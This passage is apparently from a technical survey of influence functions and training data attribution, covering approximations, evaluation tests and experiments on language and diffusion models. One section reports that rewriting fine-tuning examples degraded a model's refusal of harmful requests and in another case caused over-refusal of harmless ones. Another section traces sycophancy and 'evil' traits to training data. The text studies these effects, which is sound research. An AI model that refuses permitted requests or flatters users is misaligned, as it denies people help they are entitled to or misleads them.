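The method also assumes that the change to the training data is small, which is reasonable for one document among millions but not for a large group. In the toy model, removing 2 and 6 together shifts θ by −2. The separate influence estimates sum to −0.67, and even the rescaled estimates sum to only −1, because they ignore how the removals interact.

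Rubinstein and Hopkins tested groups of 0.1 to 5% of the training data on five image, text and sound classification tasks. They used logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. Influence functions typically underestimated the groups' effects, while the rescaled version came close to retraining. The difference was largest when the model had many parameters for each example and little regularisation.

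The loss must also be smooth. Koh and Liang tested a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is flat on one side of a kink and sloping on the other. Its second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the kink, and the scores greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they computed the scores with a slightly smoothed loss, the correlation with the true effects was 0.95.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the data alone determine the outcome of training, but real training also depends on random starting weights and the random order of examples. In the model with a + b, gradient descent changes both parameters equally. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (1.5, 1.5) with all three observations and (0.75, 0.75) without the 6. If the run without the 6 starts from (2, 0) instead, it ends at (1.75, −0.25). The value of a then rises rather than falls, but only because the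 starting point changed.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is a noisy test of influence functions. Suppose removing an example changes a loss by 0.001 on average, while repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the estimated effect to half the effect's size takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. A low correlation between influence estimates and a single retraining run may reflect this noise.

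Averaging over many training runs doesn't determine which example matters most. *f-INE* (2025) describes two harmful data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so their average effects are equal. Removing the first is safer for a single run, but removing the second is better for someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

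### A different question from retraining

In an early test on a neural network, Koh and Liang used a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, and set the damping to 0.01. Predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. They measured the actual changes by training from the existing weights for another 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates matched retraining much less closely in deep networks, and called influence functions fragile.

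Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

- **Warm start:** the estimate describes a change near the current weights, while retraining usually starts again from the initial ones.
- **Proximity:** damping penalises weights that move far from their current values.
- **Non-convergence:** if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of further training.
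- **Linearisation:** the estimate is first-order.
- **Solver:** the computation of the inverse is approximate.

The last two are errors of calculation, but the others change the quantity that the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights v that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(v, w) − (1/n) ℓⱼ(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

Dᵢ measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the current model's output. With the usual losses, using Dᵢ is equivalent to replacing the training labels with the model's own predictions. This makes the current weights optimal by construction, even if training stopped early. The second term raises the loss on example j, and the third is the damping term.

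In the toy model stopped at θ = 2, all three labels become 2. Without damping, subtracting a third of the loss on 6 moves the minimum to 0, a shift of −2. The influence estimate, −1.33, is a first-order approximation of this shift. Full retraining gives a shift of −0.5.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several networks. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss for handwritten digits:

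| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from current weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual correlations are imprecise because they use only 20 deletions per network, but those in the last column are far higher in every row. Rank correlations with the response were somewhat lower, at 0.52 for LeNet and at least 0.76 for the others. In a small two-layer language model, non-convergence was the largest source of disagreement.

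Stronger damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so an estimate can match the response better while matching retraining worse. Removing more examples sharply increases the linearisation error. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the response to the removal of a group and uses this extended response, instead of retraining, to judge its estimates.

These results show that influence functions can accurately estimate the response, but not that the response is what a user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for studying how a model acquired an ability. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the response as its standard of accuracy, but expects influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits,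 because the response stays close to the trained weights.

### Changing the parameters without changing the model

Weight-times-gradient scores can change when someone rewrites a network with different weights that compute the same function. The exact influence score doesn't have this problem. Suppose the weights w are a smooth, invertible function of new parameters u, and let A be the matrix of derivatives ∂w/∂u. Each gradient is multiplied by Aᵀ, and at a minimum the Hessian becomes AᵀHA. The score is then

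(Aᵀ∇F)ᵀ (AᵀHA)⁻¹ (Aᵀ∇ℓⱼ) = ∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

and the matrices A cancel. Away from a minimum the Hessian gains an extra term, but the cancellation still works for the Gauss-Newton matrix if it is invertible.

A weight score depends on where the parameter's zero point lies. If the toy model stores φ = θ − 4 and predicts φ + 4, the trained value of φ is −1. Its gradient on the query is still −2, but its weight score is −2, whereas the score for θ was +6. Both signs are correct, because setting φ to zero makes the model predict 4, which is closer to the query, while setting θ to zero makes it predict 0, which is farther away. The influence score for removing the observation 6 is 2 in both versions.

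Damping breaks the invariance because it adds the same λ regardless of the parameters' units. With λ = 0.01, the toy model's influence score falls from 2 to 1.98. If the model stores u = 10θ instead of θ, the curvature is 0.01, and the same λ halves the score to 1. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (2013) notes the same problem in training algorithms that should not depend on the choice of parameters. Kim (2026) proves it in *Same Function, Different Gradients* for a related score that divides squared gradients by their average over examples.

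Rotations, however, do not affect the damping term, because they leave λI unchanged. Rotating the internal space of an attention head changes its weight-times-gradient scores but not its damped influence scores. Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU neuron changes the damped influence scores but not the weight-times-gradient scores.

### Approximating the curvature

Koh and Liang estimate that computing and inverting the Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations for n examples and p weights, which is too many for a large network. They instead solve for s = H⁻¹∇F once per query and take its dot product with each training gradient. Solving for s requires only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

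They consider two ways to find s. Conjugate gradients improve a guess step by step, with a pass through all the training data at each step. LiSSA uses small random batches instead. It starts with r₀ = ∇F and repeats

rₖ = ∇F + (I − αH) rₖ₋₁

after which αrₖ approaches H⁻¹∇F. In the toy model, with α = 0.3, the successive estimates are −0.6, −1.02 and −1.31, on the way to −2. Stopping too soon gives an answer that is too small, much as extra damping would. On a large network, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for every query.

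Gradient similarity is a much simpler score that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaving the dot product of the query's gradient and the example's. This can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). An example with gradient (10, 0) scores 10 by similarity, and one with gradient (0, 2) scores 2. Dividing by the curvature, as influence functions do, changes the scores to 0.1 and 2. The first example has a large gradient, but removing it would barely move the weights because the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply in that direction.

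In a classifier that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, Koh and Liang found that many of the training images that hurt the model's recognition of a 7 were themselves 7s. When the Hessian was left out of the calculation, every 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the Hessian's curvature correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly disturb the model.

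TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the problem small enough to solve directly:

1. Compute the gradient of each example's log-odds and compress it with a random projection to perhaps a few thousand numbers. This roughly preserves dot products.
2. Treat the network as a linear model with these compressed gradients as its inputs, which turns attribution into a problem in logistic regression.
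3. Invert the small matrix of products between compressed gradients and use it in place of the inverse Hessian.
4. Average the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

The averaging reduces the noise from random training but requires training several models. TrackStar, a later method for language models, also compresses gradients and corrects for their correlations, but needs only one model. It scales each corrected gradient to length 1 so that unusually large ones don't dominate. The resulting scores can rank examples but no longer predict the size of an effect; in the toy model, every score would be 1 or −1.

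Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) works with full gradients. A weight's gradient for one token is its input times its output slope, xⱼδᵢ, so each entry of the layer's curvature matrix is the average of a product of four factors, xⱼxₗδᵢδₖ. K-FAC replaces this average with the average of xⱼxₗ times the average of δᵢδₖ, and treats different layers as independent. For the four-factor average to match the Gauss-Newton matrix, the slopes must be computed with labels sampled from the model's predictions rather than the training labels.

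A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 256 trillion entries. K-FAC instead stores two matrices of 16 million entries each and inverts them separately.

K-FAC's shortcut fails when inputs and slopes vary together. With a single weight and two equally common tokens, the true curvature is 9 if the input and slope pairs (x, δ) are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and 41 if they are (3, 3) and (1, 1). K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25 in both cases. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the actual gradients. A single weight has only one direction, so EK-FAC gives the correct 9 and 41. With many weights, it still ignores interactions between the directions.

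*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to the feed-forward layers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. For a square layer, the matrices EK-FAC stores take three times as much memory as the weights.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Work beyond one gradient per training example |
|---|---|---|
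| Gradient similarity | None | None |
| Conjugate gradients | Hessian products over all the data | Many passes through the data for each query |
| LiSSA | Hessian products over small batches | Often thousands of steps for each query |
| TRAK | One small matrix per model | Training and scoring several models |
| TrackStar | Small matrices for blocks of weights | One pass to fit them |
| K-FAC | Two matrices per layer | One pass to fit them |
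| EK-FAC | K-FAC with measured curvatures | Two passes to fit it |

Once the curvature takes little compute, the bottleneck is computing the training gradients. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much work as pretraining, which may cost millions of dollars. The EK-FAC study therefore either scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with a query or processed many queries in the same pass. Filtering by words biases the results because it can exclude an influential document that uses different vocabulary.

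*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian. It samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and measures how the loss on a training example varies with the target across those samples. The damped influence function is the first-order term of this estimate.

### Following the training run

All these methods use a single trained model, except TRAK, which averages over several. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that scores computed from the final weights can't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Trajectory methods instead follow the weights through training.

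TracIn, introduced by Garima Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, is the simplest of these methods. A training step on an example changes the query loss by about the learning rate times the dot product of the loss gradients for the example and the query. TracIn adds up these products over the steps that used the example, or in practice over a few saved checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, but it ignores how later steps undo earlier ones.

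The toy model shows why this matters. Suppose it has reached θ = 3 and training continues on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.3. Leaving the observation 6 out of one step shifts θ by −0.3. Each later step pulls θ back towards 3, leaving 70% of the shift, so after ten more steps less than 3% remains. If the observation is missing from every step, the shifts add up to

−0.3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = −1

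which is exactly the influence function's estimate. TracIn, by contrast, adds 0.6 to the observation's score at every step, without limit.

Unrolled differentiation does this calculation for a real training run by tracking how a small change at one step affects every later step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that its result approaches the influence function plus a component in flat directions as training continues. The proof requires that learning rates shrink suitably and that training converges to local minima, but the minimum need not be unique. On a regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

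Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study a version called SGD-influence. Apart from a constant for the batch size, its score for leaving example j out of step t is

ηₜ · ∇Fᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇ℓⱼ

where η is the learning rate, H the Hessian at each step and T the total number of steps. The matching test omits the example from that one update and replays the rest of the run with the same batches. This avoids most of the randomness of retraining, but it is a narrower intervention than removing the example from the dataset.

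The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Omitting an example therefore also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derive a version that tracks these averages. For an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, this version raised the rank correlation with the replayed runs from 0.12 to 0.51. It also helped in their tests on GPT-2 and Llama.

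SOURCE and MAGIC are other trajectory methods. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each, while MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run. Sindlinger and colleagues note that both should match leave-one-out retraining more closely, but are hard to use with many queries.

Most of the error that remained after Deng and colleagues' correction came from the first-order estimate. Larger learning rates make each step less linear, and errors accumulate over longer runs. With the same classifier, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.09 at 0.001. Within a batch, the rankings were more accurate for steps near the end of training, when few updates remained.

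## Tests of influence functions on language and diffusion models

Removing one document from a model's training data can change a response less than retraining with a different random seed does. Researchers therefore test influence scores on groups of examples, or check whether the top-ranked examples are ones that should matter.

### Retraining, deletion and retrieval

The most common retraining test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced alongside TRAK. It has four steps:

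1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, often containing half of the examples each, and train a model on each subset.
2. Measure the scalar target F on each model, averaged over several random seeds if possible.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores sⱼ of the examples left out.
4. Compute the rank correlation ρ between these sums and the measured targets:

LDS = ρ( Σ_{j left out of subset m} sⱼ , F(subset m) ), over m = 1, …, M

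An LDS of 1 means the scores put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. In the one-parameter toy model, leaving out the observations 1, 2 and 6 in turn gives predicted changes in query loss of −1.33, −0.67 and +2, and the query losses after retraining are 0.5, 1.125 and 6.125. The order is the same, so the LDS is 1, even though the prediction for the observation 6 is less than half the true change. The LDS therefore doesn't measure whether scores have the right size. The test also removes half the data, a far larger change than the derivation of influence functions assumes, and it is a weak test of whether the few highest-ranked examples are correct.

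Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining the model tests influence scores directly, if the result is compared with retraining after deleting an equal number of random examples. A null result is hard to interpret. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting the top twenty may change nothing, even though the model learned from all of them.

Retrieval tests don't require retraining the model. They count how many of the top-ranked examples have a known property, such as stating the fact in the query. But the researcher has to assume that the model learned from examples with that property. If it learned from others, a correct influence score will fail the test. A search engine that doesn't use the model at all can also pass the test.

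The tail-patch test is a low-compute alternative to deletion. It trains the finished model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measures the change in the probability of the response. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared the test with full retraining. Their own attribution method reverses the usual direction. It trains the model briefly towards and away from the response, then looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two versions. Reversing the direction is reasonable because the Hessian is symmetric, so the influence formula gives the same product in either order of the two gradients.

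For a small model trained on literary texts, they deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 examples for each of four responses and retrained from scratch. Deleting the examples their method ranked highest raised the loss most, and their method also had the best tail-patch results on these texts when the test used the top 20. The two checks agreed, but four responses are weak evidence. Their tail-patch measure also doesn't show whether the response became more or less likely.

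### Early results and the problem of facts

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first work to apply influence functions to language models this large, using four models with about 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Its accuracy tests compared the scores with the proximal Bregman response, not with retraining. It traced an assistant's responses using pretrained models smaller than the assistant, and the patterns of influence changed considerably with model size. The scores can help explain why a model could produce a response before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that response rather than another.

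Later work tested whether the scores identify the sources of facts. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. TrackStar scored every candidate passage, which avoids the bias of first filtering by shared words. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it still found fewer passages stating the fact than BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They also cite Ruis and colleagues, who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

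Either the scores were wrong, or the models had learned the facts partly from passages that don't state them. Retrieval alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Removing a property before training

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to check first that a model had learned a property from particular training examples. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. They then kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for those items, so influence scores for the full model should identify those sentences.

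The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a large set of facts:

- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- **Negative polarity items:** "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Facts:** relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

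The researchers used a grammatical parser to find the sentences that contained each phenomenon. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text or, for a second set of facts, on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

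Filtering clearly affected grammar. In the largest model, accuracy on negative polarity items fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on facts with at least ten supporting sentences fell by less than four percentage points, from 18.8% with the first corpus and from 20.5% with Wikipedia. Only 52 facts with the first corpus and 261 with Wikipedia met the condition that the full model got them right and the filtered one didn't.

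The team then scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect test item from its influence on the correct one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property:

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
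| Quantifiers after "there" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. This supports correcting for curvature. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, but that test suits it because the two test sentences differ only in a word such as "himself", which BM25 can search for directly. The subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 favoured any sentence about France. It did much better when ranked on the correct sentence alone.

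Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the property. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten texts mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

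The experiment used only one random seed and relatively small models. Nobody retrained the models without the related sentences, so it is unclear whether those sentences helped or were false positives.

### Sentences that teach grammar indirectly

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did run that kind of test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studying 15 grammatical phenomena in models with about 67 million parameters, trained on roughly 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that showed it directly and used EK-FAC to rank the rest by influence. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch with the same starting weights and data order.

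This lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the top 60,000 sentences by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 direct examples for the five phenomena that had enough of them to compare.

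Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3, so a general loss of grammatical ability can't explain the result. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the original models had not learned well. Accuracy on one of these was 31% before any removal, below the 50% expected from guessing.

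Direct examples of a grammatical phenomenon made up at most 34% of its 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than 19% for all but one phenomenon. A retrieval test would have counted most of the other sentences as errors, but removing sentences like them had a large effect. Low retrieval scores for grammar are therefore weak evidence against influence functions. The same may be true for facts, which Dai and colleagues did not test.

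### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Influence functions have done less well in fine-tuning, where an already capable model trains on a smaller set of example responses. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and rewrote its responses.

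Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples, but these effects were small, unstable and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions reliably increased abstention, and rewriting them as direct answers reduced it. In both cases, rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

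A similar experiment on refusing harmful requests gives concrete numbers. The table shows safety scores on HarmBench, a test of refusal, for a model that scored 0.841 without any intervention:

| Change | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
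| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that should strengthen refusal lowered the score, and doubling the weight of those that should weaken it raised the score. Rewriting examples to discourage refusal did great damage, even when the examples were random. On another set of harmful requests, choosing the examples by influence made almost no difference, with a score of 0.334 compared with 0.346 for random examples. When the examples predicted to strengthen refusal were rewritten to encourage it, the score on a test of harmless requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252 because the model refused too many of them.

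Rewriting can have a larger effect than deletion because it adds a new lesson as well as removing the old one. In the toy model, deleting the observation 2 moves θ from 3 to 3.5, but changing it to 8 moves θ to 5. The first-order estimate for rewriting is

(1/n) ∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓ_old − ∇ℓ_new)

and the usual influence score includes only the old gradient. Luo and colleagues' result shows that the scores found useful places to intervene, but it doesn't confirm what the scores predict about deletion.

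Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report similar difficulties with OLMo, an open language model. They tried many attribution methods to find the fine-tuning examples behind habits such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out those examples often had very little effect. The finding on bold text is in some doubt, because a commenter on their post made a quick attempt to replicate it and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. However, the commenter may have used different test questions.

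### A concept as the scalar target

One possible weakness is the scalar target. The loss on a sycophantic response covers all its words, including those that have nothing to do with flattery, so a document about the same subject can get a high score. Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". The target becomes

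F(w) = v · a(x, w)

where a(x, w) is the activation at a chosen layer for the text x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

They also derive faster scores by simplifying the formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how the weights affect the activations leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss at that layer. Approximating this gradient by the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response gives a score called projection difference. Dropping the model's own response leaves v · a, a simple measure of how strongly the training example expresses the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the concept target, 142 seconds with projection difference and 57 seconds with v · a.

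To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, for example insecure code or wrong medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the trait. Removal substantially reduced the trait in every case, and targeting the concept worked better than targeting the loss. The simple score v · a sometimes failed when the bad examples did not resemble the trait, such as mistakes in school mathematics.

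The ranking was less clear on real data. Fine-tuning on a public collection of conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Although v · a does not estimate the effect of retraining, training on the 5% of examples rated safest by v · a gave the best result of all, with the same instruction score and an "evil" rating of 0.8.

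These successes are consistent with the failures with OLMo. In the synthetic datasets, half the examples were deliberately bad, and fine-tuning introduced the trait. A habit like using bold text may come from thousands of ordinary examples or from earlier training, so that removing a small group of examples leaves many other sources.

### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the scores of 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately. Agreement between different kinds was low, which suggests that they may measure different things. This agreement depended on the task but was stable across models.

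They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training examples another method would rank higher. They suggest that this pairwise agreement, rather than similar rankings of the whole dataset, may explain why very different methods often do about equally well in applications. Kowal and colleagues found a comparable pattern, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between the loss and concept targets on three of their four datasets, even though both used the same gradients and curvature. Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is accurate, since both can make the same error.

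### Choosing a curvature and a loss for diffusion models

For diffusion models, the natural gradient to use in TRAK is that of the denoising loss, ‖ε − ε_w‖². Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that the gradients of other functions worked better. One was ‖ε_w‖², the squared size of the predicted noise, which is the denoising loss with the true noise set to zero. This was surprising because no one trains a model to minimise this function, and there was no theoretical reason to use it.

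Zheng and colleagues tested images generated by a small model trained on part of CIFAR-10. With 1,000 noise levels, the LDS was 15.5% for the denoising loss and 23.9% for the squared prediction. With only 10 levels, it was 5.1% and 16.2%. A version of the loss weighted to bound the image's likelihood is better justified in theory, but it reached only 5.8% with 1,000 levels. They called the method that uses the squared prediction D-TRAK and had no satisfactory explanation for its success.

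Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked more closely at the curvature. The Gauss-Newton approximation splits a loss into an inner function, which it treats as linear in the weights, and an outer function, whose curvature it keeps. For diffusion models there are at least two ways to do this:

G_output = average of 2JᵀJ

G_loss = average of ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ

J is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights. G_output treats only the network's output as linear. G_loss, which TRAK and D-TRAK use in compressed form, makes the much stronger assumption that the exponential of the negative loss is linear.

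G_output and G_loss can be very different, as the toy model shows. The model's output is θ, and the ½ in its loss cancels the factor of 2, so G_output is 1, which is the true curvature. The slopes of the loss on the three observations are 2, 1 and −3, so G_loss is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.67. Using G_loss would reduce the influence score of the observation 6 from 2 to 0.43. If the model fitted every observation perfectly, G_loss would be zero, but the curvature would still be 1.

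Setting the noise to zero changes G_loss but not G_output, because the correct noise doesn't appear in G_output. Some of D-TRAK's advantage may therefore come from accidentally improving a poor curvature matrix.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues approximate G_output with EK-FAC. With the denoising loss as the target, their method had a higher LDS than both TRAK and D-TRAK in every setting. It was also less sensitive to damping, which helps because tuning the damping to maximise the LDS requires training many models. On CIFAR images, deleting the 2% or 10% of training examples that their method ranked highest and then retraining consistently raised the loss on the generated image more than doing the same with the other methods' rankings.

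But the same experiments exposed three problems:

- Scores for the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes at a lower level well, sometimes better than scores for the lower level itself.
- The scores predicted that removing some groups of images would lower the loss on a generated image, but removal mostly raised it.
- With enough training data, the probability of generating a given image hardly depended on which half of the data the model had seen.

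The last result makes it harder to use influence scores to settle a copyright claim. If removing half the dataset barely changes the probability of an image, removing one artist's work is unlikely to change it much either. A method could rank the works correctly even if the differences between them are too small to matter. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for exploring a model and choosing data, but not yet for tasks that need an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

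Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, object to giving each training image a single score, because one image may shape a picture's subject and another its style, yet both can get the same score. Their method runs the model twice on the same noisy image, with prompts that differ in one factor, and records how the difference in the model's internal activations changes as the noise is removed. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked it for red triangles. When they looked for the source of the shape, 92% of their method's top ten images were triangles, compared with 34% for TRAK and 1% for D-TRAK. This retrieval test shows that the method finds images with the right shape, but it doesn't show that removing them would change the output.

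### Learning how much each part of the model should count

Influence methods usually add up contributions from all the layers they cover. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, found that some layers are much more informative than others. When they computed scores for Stable Diffusion from one group of parameters at a time, the LDS varied widely, and it was highest in the later blocks that build up the image. They therefore give each group j, such as a layer, a coefficient cⱼ:

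score = Σⱼ cⱼ · (group j's contribution to the original score)

The true influences are unknown, so Li and colleagues learn the coefficients from the scores themselves. For a set of queries, they adjust the coefficients to maximise the ratio of the average of the k highest scores to the overall size of all the scores. Suppose one layer gives four training examples scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1, −1, 1 and −1. With k = 1, the ratio is 3/3 = 1 for the first layer and 1/2 for the second, so the first gets more weight. The procedure favours layers that single out a few examples, on the assumption that scattered scores are mostly noise. Learning the coefficients usually takes less than a minute once the separate contributions are available.

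A layer could single out the wrong examples, so the method needs an independent test. Li and colleagues measured the LDS on new queries, before and after adding the coefficients:

| Method | GPT-2 Small, Wikipedia text | Stable Diffusion, paintings | Small diffusion model, CIFAR images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (gradient similarity) | 6.3% → 9.2% | 17.6% → 22.0% | 1.4% → 8.5% |
| TRAK | 12.7% → 14.6% | 18.4% → 22.2% | 8.5% → 10.6% |
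| EK-FAC | 15.1% → 18.3% | – | – |
| D-TRAK | – | 22.7% → 25.2% | 10.2% → 12.2% |

The coefficients helped in every case, but the scores still predicted the order of retrained models only weakly. The methods ranked differently on the tail-patch test. On GPT-2, one training step on the examples chosen by TRAK raised the probability of the text by 7.9%, compared with 6.1% for EK-FAC, which had the higher LDS. The best method therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict the effects of training on random subsets or to find a few helpful examples.

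Separate coefficients can also target one aspect of an image. Li and colleagues learned coefficients from queries that varied only the subject. These coefficients raised the share of top-ten images with the right subject from 19% to 51%, while the share with the right style fell from 62% to 31%.

With an exact Hessian and a small enough change to the data, these coefficients should all be 1, so any that differ from 1 compensate for errors in the approximation. They are unrelated to the sizes of the model's weights. Zeroing a weight changes it by its own value, but retraining changes it by a different amount, which the inverse Hessian already estimates.

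Multiplying both gradients by the model's weights would have another meaning. Since w · ∂ℓ/∂w is the gradient with respect to log|w|, the result would be

Σᵢ wᵢ² · ∂F/∂wᵢ · ∂ℓⱼ/∂wᵢ

which is gradient similarity for a model that stores the logarithms of its weights. Large weights would always count for more, whether or not their gradients helped to identify influential examples.
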